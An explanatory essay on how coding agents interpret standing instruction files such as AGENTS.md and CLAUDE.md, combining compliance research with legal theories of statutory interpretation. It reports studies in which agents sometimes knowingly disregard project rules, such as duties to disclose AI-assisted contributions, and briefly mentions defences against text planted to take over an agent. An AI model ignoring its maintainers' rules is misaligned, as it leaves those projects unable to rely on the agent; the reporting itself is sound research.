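# How coding agents should read standing natural-language instruction files

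## What instruction files are and how they reach the model

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read, change and run code for a developer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. An agent begins each session with an empty conversation, so developers write what they would otherwise have to repeat (how to build the project, which style to follow, what to leave alone) in an instruction file. This is a plain-text file, kept in the project's repository or in the user's own folder, that the agent reads at the start of every session.

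The writer of an instruction file cannot know which tasks will come. Months later, an agent may find a line too vague to settle the case at hand, two lines that contradict each other, or a command that no longer works, and it still has to do something. Judges have long had much the same trouble with statutes and contracts, so how a coding agent should read its standing instructions is partly a legal question as well as an engineering one.

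### The files and their authors

The two main formats are CLAUDE.md, which is specific to Claude Code, and AGENTS.md, which many agents share. OpenAI, Google, Cursor and other agent makers developed AGENTS.md together, and a foundation under the Linux Foundation now maintains it. On its website, the maintainers call it a README for agents, after the file that introduces a project to human readers. It is ordinary Markdown with no required fields. Claude Code has supported AGENTS.md since September 2026, but by default uses it only where it finds no CLAUDE.md.

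An instruction file can be very short. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the AGENTS.md of Sunbeam, a Python library for genetic analysis, which has about twenty lines. It opens "Dear Agents," and lists the main folders. Contributors must reformat the code with the tool black, and make sure the unit tests pass or explain why they do not. Another project in the study has a file of 329 lines in 74 sections.

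*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) covers 22,854 public repositories on the hosting site GitHub, each with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and some activity in the 90 days before 16 October 2026. Of these, 6,006 (26.3%) have a CLAUDE.md or an AGENTS.md in their top folder. Among the 89 most-starred repositories, the share is 59.6%. When a project has both files, one usually just points to the other.

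The median set of instructions is 818 words long, and one in ten exceeds 3,010 words. Zarzycki used language models to split the files into 341,852 statements and classify them. In the average repository, 52.6% of statements are rules, 29.8% describe the project, and the rest are references such as commands and pointers. Most rules concern code conventions, building the project and how the agent should work. The most common specific demands are to verify the work before declaring it done (49.7% of repositories) and to write tests (48.2%). These percentages are less precise than they look. On a sample of 60 statements, a human reviewer agreed with the models 82 to 83% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description, but only 43 to 50% of the time on its subject area.

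Most directives (statements that require, forbid or permit something) come with no reason attached, which makes it hard to work out what they are for. The share without a reason is 74.0%, and only 10.8% of repositories cite an incident or other evidence anywhere. The models marked only 3.5% of directives as vague, but 40.5% of repositories contain at least one, so an agent that works across many projects will meet them regularly.

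It can also be unclear whose intention a rule expresses. Claude Code and Codex each have a command, /init, that drafts the file from the existing code, and 15.8% of instruction sets still show signs of such a generator. Some software frameworks also insert their own text. Zarzycki found some trace of a generator, a tool, shared text or AI authorship in a third of instruction sets, counting files that first appeared in a change signed by an agent. However, developers edited 81.8% of the sets after creating them.

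Projects that maintain instruction files in several formats can give different agents different instructions. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared 386 pairs of corresponding sections by hand and found divergent guidance in 16.1%. In Dawarich, a location-tracking application, AGENTS.md specifies Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting, while CLAUDE.md requires Biome. Codex loads AGENTS.md and Claude Code, by default, loads CLAUDE.md, so both agents may miss the discrepancy.

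### From the folder to the model

The harness is the program that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. It copies the text of the instruction file into the request it sends, so the model never opens the file. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the order in which Codex assembles this input. Each message in the request has a role, a label that marks how much weight its content should have.

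1. The request begins with a system message, the definitions of the tools the agent can use, and OpenAI's standing instructions for the model.
2. A message in the developer role describes which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission. A second one may carry extra instructions from the user's configuration.
3. A message in the user role carries the instruction files, gathered from several places, with the more specific ones later.
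4. Another message in the user role gives the current folder and the type of command line.
5. The user's own request comes last.

The model then answers with text or with a tool call, such as a request to display a file. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the list and sends the whole list again. The project's code reaches the model only as tool output, after the instruction file.

Claude Code works similarly. It collects the CLAUDE.md files from the current folder and every folder above it and joins them from the outermost inwards. According to Anthropic's documentation, the text goes into a user message after the system prompt (the instructions that the agent's maker places before everything the user writes). Claude Code adds a subfolder's file later, when the agent first works on something there. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026)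 quotes the preamble that Claude Code adds: "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior", followed by an order to follow them "exactly as written". Codex adds no such sentence. It heads the message with "AGENTS.md instructions for" and the project's path, and wraps the content in a tag named INSTRUCTIONS. Anthropic's advice to users is milder than its preamble, describing the files as context that Claude tries to follow, with no guarantee of strict compliance.

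Both harnesses thus deliver the maintainers' text in the user role, though the user may never have read it. The model receives the code as information rather than as instructions. Xu and Wu stress this difference because developers train models to rank instructions above tool output, to keep text planted in a web page or file from taking over the agent.

Some of what maintainers write in instruction files never reaches the model. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex stops adding files once their combined size reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default. Claude Code removes block-level HTML comments, which Anthropic recommends for notes to human maintainers, so the model never sees a reason for an instruction if it is recorded only in such a comment. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), based on a reading of the source code of eleven agents,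 describes a stricter filter in Hermes, one of the eleven. Hermes scans each instruction file for signs of planted text and blocks the entire file if it finds any.

Instruction text that reaches the model arrives with a lot of other text. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its main model. They ran every release in a clean container with the same 21-character prompt and intercepted the request with a local server. For the latest Claude Code release in the study, the request was 74,078 characters long. Tool definitions made up 77.4% of it, the system prompt 13%, and the user's prompt 0.03%.

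That last figure needs some care, because a real task description is longer than 21 characters and the researchers ran the agents in an empty folder with no instruction file. A file of the census's median length would add perhaps 5,000 characters, about 6% of the enlarged request, and a 500-character task description would still be less than 1%. So the instruction file would typically be several times longer than the user's message but much shorter than the text from the agent's maker.

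The maker's text also contains instructions that compete with those in the file. In 492 of the 493 captured Claude Code releases, the command-line tool's description instructs the model to sign commits (saved changes to the project) with a line naming Claude as co-author. Zarzycki found that 7.5% of repositories with rules on commit messages forbid such attribution. Maintainers of those projects are contradicting a text that they have probably never seen and that changes without notice. Across a long run of earlier releases, Claude Code's request banned code comments unless the user asked for them. Since release 2.1.154, the model has instead been instructed to match the comment density of the existing code. An unchanged CLAUDE.md rule against comments would have been redundant under the old text but can conflict with the new one.

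### A specimen file

The following AGENTS.md is invented. It belongs to a small Python project.

```
# AGENTS.md

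## Code
- Keep functions short.
- Add a docstring to every function.
- Use print() for progress messages.

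## Workflow
- Run the full test suite before every commit.
- Run make verify before finishing.

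## Review notes
- Do not add docstrings.
```

"Keep functions short" is a vague instruction because its wording doesn't settle whether some functions comply. A five-line function is short and a four-hundred-line function is not, but a forty-line function could count as either. Anthropic advises against such instructions and recommends ones concrete enough to verify, such as "Use 2-space indentation".

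"Run the full test suite before every commit" is clear, but it is harder to apply when the task is to correct a typo in the README, the suite takes twenty minutes, and no test depends on the README. The instruction covers this commit, although running the suite would not serve its likely purpose of keeping broken code out of the project's history. The sample file on the AGENTS.md website has nearly the same line, and the format's developers have not always handled such cases the same way. Their published FAQ has the agent attempt the "relevant" checks. The system message released with OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) required the agent to run every programmatic check in an AGENTS.md, even after a change to documentation. Under that message, Codex would run the full suite for the typo unless the user told it to skip the tests.

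The two lines about docstrings (short descriptions placed inside a function) are conflicting instructions, meaning that in some situations no agent can obey both. An agent has to break one of them when it writes a new function, but not when it corrects the README.

The instruction "Use print() for progress messages" is stale if it was accurate when written but every module in the project has since moved to logging, Python's standard system for recording what a program does. The agent can still obey it, but the resulting code will be unlike everything around it. "Run make verify before finishing" is unsatisfiable if a developer has deleted the verify target, the named recipe that the command would run, because no available action fulfils the instruction as it stands. The agent can ignore the line, run the closest check it can find, rebuild the target, or report the problem, but the file doesn't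 specify which.

### Misreading a rule and failing to follow it

Suppose an agent commits the README correction without running the tests. It may have read the rule as covering only commits that change code, or it may have read it as covering this commit too and still skipped the tests, perhaps because the line was far back in a long input. The command log is identical in both cases, so it can't be used to separate interpretation (deciding what the rule requires here) from compliance (doing what the agent has decided the rule requires).

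Misinterpretation and noncompliance are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies. If the agent misread the rule about running tests, the rule's author can reword it to say "before every commit, including changes to documentation". If the agent read the rule correctly and did not follow it, rewording may achieve little. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice addresses both problems without separating them. It recommends more specific wording, which mainly helps with interpretation, and a limit of about 200 lines per file, which helps with compliance because longer files reduce adherence. For actions that must happen at a fixed point, Anthropic recommends a hook, a command that the harness runs whatever the model does. A hook that runs the tests before each commit settles the interpretation in advance and removes the compliance problem, so the tests run even when the commit only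 fixes a typo.

To tell the two failures apart, a researcher can ask the agent what the rule requires before it acts, or vary the wording while keeping the task fixed. Both methods are imperfect, because an agent's stated reading may not be what drives its behaviour. The researcher can also check that the rule reached the model. A line beyond Codex's size limit does not, and neither better wording nor a more obedient model will fix that.

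The same distinction limits what a compliance rate can mean. The rate is the share of applicable instructions that the agent carried out, or the share of runs in which it carried out a given instruction, so someone must first decide what counts as carrying it out. This is mostly easy for "Run the full test suite before every commit", but the result for "Keep functions short" depends on the length limit the researcher picked. No agent that writes a function can score 100% on the docstring lines.

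### Why law is worth consulting

Courts have long applied written rules to cases their authors did not foresee. A judge must decide the case even if the statute is unclear, and must give reasons that other judges will later examine. Two rival views of how to read a rule came out of this practice. Textualism is the view that a rule means what its words would convey to a reasonable reader, whatever its author hoped to achieve. Purposivism is the view that a rule should be read to achieve its author's purpose. Courts also use canons of construction, which are conventional rules of thumb for settling what a text means, such as preferring the specific provision to the general one.

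For the typo, textualism points towards running the tests, since "every commit" includes this one, and purposivism probably points towards skipping them. The canon about specific provisions doesn't help with the docstring lines, because neither is more specific than the other. Makers of agents have already taken positions on how to read instructions, perhaps without meaning to. The phrase "exactly as written" in Claude Code's preamble suggests a textualist reading, and the word "relevant" on the AGENTS.md website suggests a purposivist one.

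The comparison is imperfect, because a legislature cannot answer a question during a trial, whereas a maintainer can often answer one during a task and correct the file the same day. Courts can also look for a statute's purpose in its preamble or the record of its debate. Three quarters of directives give no reason, so an agent will usually have to infer their purpose from the code and the task.

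## Clear rules in 268 repositories: how often agents follow them

When an agent departs from a vague rule, that is evidence of interpretation only if agents follow clear rules more reliably. We therefore first need to know how often they follow clear rules.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, looked at how often agents followed clear rules in finished work. They matched 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 commits that agents made while those versions were in place, across 268 public repositories. The agents were Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's Copilot coding agent.

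### From an instruction to a verdict

A small language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files and marked the 6,552 that were explicit, called for a concrete action, and could be checked by looking at the changed files. "Run the linter" fails the last criterion because a linter, which checks code for style and likely errors, may leave no trace in those files.

A second model then wrote ten short scripts for each remaining instruction, each of which takes a commit and returns yes or no. For a rule that method names must be in camelCase, a script checks the method names in the changed files. The model also invented ten pairs of test commits, with one commit in each pair obeying the instruction and the other breaking it. Voria and colleagues accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and its results largely matched those of at least one other script.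 They obtained scripts for 4,123 instructions. For 2,053 of those, at least one commit changed the right kind of file, which gave 18,594 verdicts in total.

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to. They followed 54.4% of instructions in every applicable commit, 37.3% in none and 8.3% in only some. Copilot averaged 66.0%, Claude Code 52.2% and Codex 51.2%. Among instructions with at least five applicable commits, Copilot's lead over Claude Code persists, but its lead over Codex is no longer statistically significant. Projects that use Copilot may also write easier instructions. Agents followed instructions about implementation details more often (63.6%) than those about testing (49.2%), and the comparison between agents doesn't adjust for the mix of instruction types.

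The split between "always" and "never" is partly a product of the method. Half of the instructions had three or fewer applicable commits, and the 26.3% with exactly one could only score 0% or 100%. Small samples don't fully explain the split, since 86.2% of instructions with at least five commits also scored at one of the extremes. But the scripts checked each changed file whole, without separating out the lines the agent wrote, so a file that broke the naming rule before the agent edited it can fail in every commit that touches it.

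Some scripts also measured the wrong thing. Voria and colleagues checked 94 by hand and found that 67 (71.3%) implemented the instruction correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the instruction file, such as a particular filename, as the requirement itself. Such a script rejects most ordinary commits, so some instructions were probably counted as "never followed" because their scripts were wrong. Scripts can also overcount compliance, since 62.3% of the accepted ones return a yes when a commit contains nothing relevant to check. A filter on file types removes many of these cases but not all. Voria and colleagues could not determine the net effect of these errors, so 59.8% is best read as a rough figure.

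Better scripts would not fix two other limits. A commit doesn't record the steps that led to it, so the count mostly leaves out rules about running tests or asking permission. A commit also doesn't show what the agent would have done without the instruction. For example, an agent that uses camelCase in a JavaScript project would very likely have used it anyway.

### Habit and obedience

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around that last problem. It has 60 coding tasks, each with several user messages. Each task also has 25 to 35 rules, spread across the system prompt, the project's instruction file, the user's messages, and the descriptions of tools and skills (reusable guides to a kind of task). Twelve models did every task three times, and 256 rules were judged.

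Huang and colleagues ran tasks on nine models with the rule withheld to find the models' default behaviour. If at least five models behaved alike, the researchers counted that behaviour as the default. They labelled many of the other rules by judgment. A rule that opposes the default is "against-prior". Accuracy is the share of pass-or-fail verdicts that are passes, and against-prior accuracy is the same share among against-prior rules only.

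Suppose two agents each receive 100 verdicts, 50 on rules that match their habits and 50 on rules that oppose them. The first agent ignores the instructions, so it passes the first 50 and fails the rest, for an accuracy of 50% and an against-prior accuracy of zero. The second gives up its habits half the time when told to, so it passes 75. Its accuracy is 75%, but its against-prior accuracy is only 50%, because the instructions changed its behaviour in half of the cases where they required a change.

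The measured accuracies run from 72.1% for StepFun-3.5 to 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. Against-prior accuracy runs from 66.1% to 78.6%, and it is lower than accuracy for every model, by 5.8 points on average. That gap understates the effect of habit, because overall accuracy already includes the against-prior verdicts, which make up 19,449 of the 37,616. If *w* is their share, *A* is against-prior accuracy and *R* is accuracy on all the other rules, then

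accuracy = *w* × *A* + (1 − *w*) × *R*, and so *R* − *A* = (accuracy − *A*) / (1 − *w*).

With *w* at about 0.517, a gap of 5.8 points corresponds to a difference of about 12 points between against-prior rules and the rest. For Claude Opus 4.7, the two rates are roughly 79% and 94%. These figures are approximate because *w* varies slightly between models.

The compliance levels depend heavily on which model judges. GPT-5.2 had a part in 86.8% of the verdicts, and when Claude Opus 4.7 judged a sample again, the two models agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 verdicts that could be compared, which is not much better than chance. The effect of habit is better supported, because all twelve models still did worse on rules labeled against-prior among the 5,013 verdicts that a program decided without a model. However, the labels describe what most of the nine test models did, and a given model in the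 main panel may have had a different habit.

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) provides a different kind of evidence about habit. Its benchmark, SWE-CC, contains 823 mandatory rules from the contributor documentation of twelve Python projects, including Django, with a program to check whether each rule was followed. Agents had to fix 500 real issues and submit each fix as a pull request, a proposed change for the maintainers to review. In one setting, the prompt told the agent to consult the documentation at a given address. In the other, the agent got a local file with all the rules and an instruction to read it. The study tested four models in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands.

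When agents had to look up the rules, they tried to do so in 28.9% of runs and found any of the text in only 12.6%. They still followed 55.7% of the applicable rules in mini-SWE-agent and 58.2% in OpenHands. Most of that compliance must come from habit or from what the models learned about these well-known projects in training. Supplying the rules raised the averages to 64.4% and 67.0%. The best combination, DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenHands, reached 71.2%. Kimi K2.5 in mini-SWE-agent gained only one percentage point, to 56.9%, but it opened the file in fewer than half of its runs. Claude Code and Codex avoid the problem of unopened files by putting the file's text into the request.

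The gain from supplying the rules varies a great deal by subject. These are the average compliance rates in OpenHands:

| Subject of the rule | Agent must look it up | Rules supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Specialized changes | 72.8% | 69.3% |
| Tests and test style | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Git and commit conventions | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Documentation and docstrings | 62.2% | 62.6% |
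| Code and quality | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| Pull request and release details | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 20.6% | 30.7% |

Telling agents the rules barely changes how often they follow style rules, because models already write conventional Python. Compliance with commit conventions rises by almost 27 points. An agent is unlikely to guess that Django commit subjects should be in the past tense and end with a full stop, but can easily comply once told. Agents have low compliance rates on rules about AI-assisted contributions, such as a duty to disclose the tools used. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain these rates, and agents sometimes knowingly disregard such rules.

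SWE-CC's programs can read the agent's command log, so they also cover some of what a commit leaves out. In runs that fixed the issue, 50.3% of violations occurred in the steps along the way, such as committing without running the tests. These checks are also imperfect. Two engineers accepted 87.2% of a sample of 150, and Dang and colleagues class 64% of all the checks as approximations of their rule.

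### A rule no agent follows by accident

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested an instruction that models would not follow out of habit. The instruction file required Claude Code to begin the body of every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. Without an instruction file, the models wrote this marker in none of 1,669 functions, so every marker in the other sessions was due to the instruction. The instruction is also so simple that misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why a model left the marker out.

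McMillan varied four features of the instruction files in an experiment with 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions. The sessions used two TypeScript projects and mostly Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each condition had 50 sessions, split evenly among five coding tasks.

| Feature | Share of functions with the marker |
|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25 lines: 60.0%; 100 lines: 65.2%; 250 lines: 67.7%; 500 lines: 64.0% |
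| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | top: 67.7%; a quarter down: 63.2%; middle: 64.0%; three quarters down: 64.0%; bottom: 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone: 67.7%; with AGENTS.md: 68.2%; with AGENTS.md and two subfolder files: 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in AGENTS.md | absent: 63.7%; present: 64.1% |

None of the four features had a statistically detectable effect. A null result can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one, so McMillan also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". They favour "no effect" by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for the contradictory rule. They give no such support for position or the number of files, where the data only make effects larger than about six points unlikely.

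The result for length fits poorly with Anthropic's advice to stay under about 200 lines, at least for files of up to 500 lines and a rule this simple. The result for contradiction is more surprising. The line in AGENTS.md banned all comments inside function bodies except documentation, and the marker is such a comment, so no agent could obey both instructions. Agents still added the marker as often as they did without the ban. A court would expect the same result under the canon that a specific provision overrides a general one, since a demand for one particular comment is narrower than a ban on comments. The experiment can't show that specificity was the cause, because the marker instruction also came with a reason and was in the main file, and either could have helped.

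The coding task affected compliance far more than the layout of the files did. Agents marked 84.4% of functions when they built a button component and 45.1% when they reworked an existing sidebar. The sidebar was the only task that consisted mainly of changing existing code, so it is unclear whether working with existing code caused the lower rate. Compliance also varied by model and project. Claude Opus 4.6 marked 54.9% of functions, compared with 67.7% for Sonnet 4.6, and Sonnet's rate fell to 56.7% in the larger of the two projects.

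Agents also complied less as they wrote more code in a session. Each additional function lowered the odds of a marker by about 5.6%. At a steady rate of decline, an agent with a 75% chance of marking its first function (odds of 3 to 1) would have about a 63% chance of marking its eleventh. The actual decline was steep when agents built an analytics page, but there was no overall trend when they added a login system. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and had not planned to test it, so it needs replication.

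These lapses look like plain noncompliance rather than misreadings of the rule. Agents that omitted the marker typically first did so at the fourth function, and they still marked 55.0% of the functions after that. An agent that had read the rule as excluding some kind of function should have consistently left the marker off functions of that kind. In 112 sessions the agent explicitly acknowledged the instruction, yet 28% of the functions in those sessions lacked the marker.

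Newer models follow such rules more often, but still not reliably. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added a Python version of the marker rule to the real instruction files of ten repositories and ran 86 tasks with four wordings of the rule. They counted a session as compliant only if every function had the marker, a stricter standard than McMillan's. Claude Opus 5 complied in 78.0% of sessions when the rule began with the direct order "Add the comment", and in 77.2% when the same sentence also gave a reason. It complied in 70.7% with the prohibition "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment", and in 64.2% with "If you add or modify a Python function, add the comment". Claude Sonnet 5 ranged from 71.6% with the direct order to 17.3% with the prohibition. Two open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), tested in a different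 harness, stayed below 21% with every wording.

All four sentences require the same thing, and a judge would treat them as one rule. Yet Sonnet 5 was four times as likely to obey one version as another. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence of each type, so the difference may come from these particular sentences rather than from conditionals or prohibitions in general. Either way, varying the wording is a weaker test of interpretation than it seems, because rewording a rule can change behaviour a great deal without changing the rule's meaning.

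If an agent departs from a vague rule in a third of its runs, that rate is not evidence of how it interprets the rule, because good models depart from clear rules about as often. Departures that depend on the circumstances would be better evidence. For example, an agent might run the tests before nearly every code change but almost never before correcting the README.

### Whether the files help with the task

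Several studies measure whether instruction files help agents succeed at their tasks, rather than how often agents follow the files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 138 tasks from repositories with instruction files. The developers' own files raised the share of tasks solved by 2.4 percentage points on average, and model-generated files lowered it by 2 points. Neither change was statistically significant, but costs rose by roughly a fifth. The agents were still following instructions. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't.

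These findings are compatible because a task counts as solved when the code passes its tests, and the tests don't check which package manager the agent used or how it worded the commit. Files can raise the success rate only if they contain something the agent needed for the solution and would not have found by itself. Success and compliance also differed in SWE-CC, where DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenHands fixed 94.4% of the issues but complied with 63.8% of the rules it had to look up. *OctoBench* (2026), a benchmark of 217 coding tasks, reports a systematic gap of the same kind across eight models.

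*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared runs with and without AGENTS.md in three Python projects. Claude Code solved 55.6% of its tasks with the file and 53.3% without it, while Codex solved 56.9% with it and 58.8% without it. The study was so small that it would have missed a 30-point effect almost half the time. Khatri judged that the near misses generally came from faulty or badly chosen implementations, which a fact about the repository would not have fixed.

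One of the three projects, a compiler called opshin, has an AGENTS.md warning that the full test suite takes more than twenty minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it. The comparison covers only a handful of tasks, and Khatri calls it exploratory. If the result holds up, the warning saved a good deal of waiting, which was presumably its purpose, but the success rate would not measure the time saved.

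## A shoes-off rule: wording against purpose

An apartment owner bans shoes indoors to keep the floor clean. A visitor who walks in wearing brand-new shoes breaks the wording of the rule but leaves the floor clean, while one who walks in barefoot with very dirty feet follows the wording but makes a mess. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used cases like these to test whether language models judge rule-breaking by a rule's wording, its purpose or both.

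If the example line "Run the full test suite before every commit" is meant to keep broken code out of the project's history, it produces the same four kinds of case.

| What the conduct breaks | Shoes rule | Test rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and purpose | Walking in with dirty boots | Committing broken code without running the tests |
| Neither | Walking in with clean bare feet | Running the tests, seeing them pass and committing |
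| Wording only | Walking in with brand-new shoes | Committing a README correction without running the tests |
| Purpose only | Walking in with very dirty bare feet | Running the tests, seeing them fail and committing anyway |

In the last case, the agent runs the tests, sees them fail, and then commits. This satisfies the wording of the line, which requires only that the tests be run, but few maintainers would call it compliance.

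### How people and models judge such cases

The experiment used four rules: the ban on shoes, and bans on dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park and shooting wild animals. Each participant read all four kinds of case for every rule, sixteen in total, and rated on a seven-point scale whether the person in the story had broken the rule. The participants were 115 people and 240 separate runs of each of four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B.

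Some participants saw stories that earlier researchers had published, and others saw new ones that went online only after the models' training data ended. A model could have memorised typical answers to the old stories but not the new ones.

Both wording and purpose affected how strongly every model agreed that a person had broken the rule. Breaking the wording raised people's agreement ratings by 3.1 points in the old stories and 2.8 in the new. It raised the models' ratings by 3.1 to 4.2 points in the old stories and 2.6 to 3.5 in the new. Breaking the purpose raised the models' ratings by 1.7 to 2.6 points in the old stories and 2.4 to 3.2 in the new. The results pool all four rules, so there is no separate figure for shoes.

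The researchers expected the two sets of stories to give the same results, but people and all four models put slightly less weight on wording in the new stories. This is good evidence against memorisation, because the models could not have learned from published answers about a difference that nobody had yet noticed.

Nunes and colleagues later repeated the test with Qwen 3, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, using four different system prompts and reversing the rating scale in half the conditions. Wording and purpose still affected the ratings under every prompt and scale, and wording had the stronger effect. The models' average ratings correlated closely with people's (median 0.91, lowest 0.78).

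Agreement on average can hide large differences between models. In another of the experiments, the models gave yes-or-no verdicts on a larger set of published stories. Claude 3 Opus judged almost entirely by the wording, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro's verdicts were not far from chance. When the conduct broke only the wording, Claude found a violation 89% of the time if the prompt mentioned a four-second limit, and 98% if it called for fifteen seconds of reflection. Gemini's figures were 54% and 70%. When the conduct broke only the purpose, Claude found a violation in 18% and 24% of cases under the same two prompts, and Gemini in 46% and 49%.

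The time limits were real for the people in the original study but imaginary for the models, which produced a single-token answer either way. People who had to wait fifteen seconds before answering relied more on the rule's wording than people who had to answer within four seconds. Breaking the wording raised the share of "violation" verdicts by 66 percentage points among those who waited and by 48 among those under time pressure. Breaking the purpose raised it by 24 and 39 points, respectively.

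The nearest equivalent for a model is its reasoning setting, which controls how much reasoning it can write before answering. Nunes and colleagues varied this setting in five models released by July 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and found no detectable difference for most of them. Sonnet 5 changed in the opposite direction to people, giving the wording less weight at high effort. Breaking the wording raised its "violation" verdicts by 79 points at low effort and 69 at high effort. Changing the reasoning setting probably won't let a developer control how literally an agent reads rules.

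Unlike most instruction files, each story in the experiment gave the rule's purpose. The models also judged someone else's conduct, whereas a coding agent has to act, and McMillan's marker experiment showed that an agent can acknowledge a rule and then fail to follow it. Still, the results make it hard to argue that agents read rules literally because they can't read them any other way.

### Vehicles in the park

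The ban on vehicles comes from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who in 1958 imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubtful cases. "Vehicle" plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or roller skates. A judge can simply apply the rule to cases in the core, but has to decide cases in the penumbra on other grounds, such as what the rule is meant to achieve.

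Lon Fuller replied in the same journal that purpose matters in core cases too. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is a vehicle by any definition, but the rule doesn't obviously exclude this one. Fuller thought an ordinary car seems an easy case only because everyone already knows what such a rule is for.

Fuller's second example closely resembles the shoes experiment. A law punishes sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest one man who nodded off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train, and another who had settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. If the law was meant to stop people using stations as lodgings, the first man violated only its wording and the second defied only its purpose.

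Hart's defenders, including the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, answer that the truck is puzzling only because the word does cover it. A reader has to understand that the rule bans the truck before finding the ban silly, so words must have some meaning apart from the rule's purpose. The shoes experiment fits both positions fairly well, because wording and purpose each affected people's verdicts when the other stayed the same.

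Hart's distinction helps sort problems in an instruction file. "Keep functions short" is a penumbra problem. The README correction is like Fuller's truck. It is clearly a commit, and the only question is whether that is enough for the rule to apply.

### Two ways to be faithful to a legislature

According to Brannon's guide for the US Congress, *Statutory Interpretation* (2023), modern textualists and purposivists both accept that judges should carry out the legislature's will, and that its actual intention about an unforeseen case is usually unknowable. Both therefore consider a hypothetical person's intention instead. Purposivists ask what a reasonable legislator would have been trying to achieve with the statute, and textualists ask what a reasonable English speaker would mean by its words.

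The Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* shows the difference. A statute let parents who won a case about their disabled child's education recover "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs". One family also wanted the fees of an expert who had helped them. The majority refused because the text mentions attorneys' fees but not expert fees. Justice Breyer dissented, relying on the statute's aim of guaranteeing these children a good public education and on what Congress had said about costs. He conceded that his reading was "linguistically the less natural" but thought it was more likely what Congress wanted.

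Textualists defend their approach partly on the ground that only the text has passed through the legislature. A clumsy phrase may be the result of a compromise, and a judge who tidies it up may take away something that one side bargained for. If courts reliably keep to the words, legislators can also set a limit and know that courts will apply it as written. Textualists also worry that judges who look for unexpressed intentions may "find" whatever they already preferred.

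Purposivists reply that legislatures pass laws to solve problems, so a reading that leaves the problem unsolved is hardly faithful to the legislature. Legislators write in general terms because they can't foresee every case, and they expect courts to handle the rest sensibly. Henry Hart and Albert Sacks proposed that judges presume legislators to be "reasonable men pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably", unless the text unmistakably shows otherwise. Some purposivists also reverse the argument about discretion, saying that a judge who has to account for the purpose and the legislative record as well as the words may have less freedom than one who has only an ambiguous sentence to explain.

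The main objection to purposivism is that several hundred legislators may not share a purpose. They vote for the same bill for different reasons, and the record of their debates often contradicts itself. The main objection to textualism is that it can produce results nobody wanted.

Textualists can avoid the worst of those results through the absurdity doctrine, which lets a court depart from a text's plain meaning when following it would be absurd. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), the Supreme Court refused to apply a law against obstructing the mail to a sheriff who had delayed the mail by arresting a carrier on a murder charge. The Court cited an old law of Bologna against drawing blood in the streets, which did not apply to a surgeon who drew blood to treat a man who had collapsed there.

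If "absurd" just means "contrary to the purpose", the absurdity doctrine turns textualism into purposivism. Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, two leading textualists, therefore confined the doctrine to outcomes that no reasonable person could approve. The legal scholar John Manning, also a textualist, argued in 2003 that courts should give it up altogether, because a judge who departs from a statute's words to avoid an absurd result is again guessing at the legislature's intention.

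Few judges hold strictly to either theory. Most purposivists treat the text as an outer limit, and most textualists will consider the problem a statute addressed. Brannon cites a survey of 42 federal appeals judges that described their usual approach as "intentional eclecticism".

### Which arguments carry over

The argument from compromise has little force for a file that one developer wrote in a minute. Nobody bargained over the test rule, so a flexible reading doesn't take away a concession anyone won. The argument has more force in large projects, where several maintainers may argue about a line before accepting it. The argument from democratic authority doesn't apply to these files at all. A statute binds people because a legislature enacted those particular words, whereas a maintainer's wishes would count just as much in a chat message.

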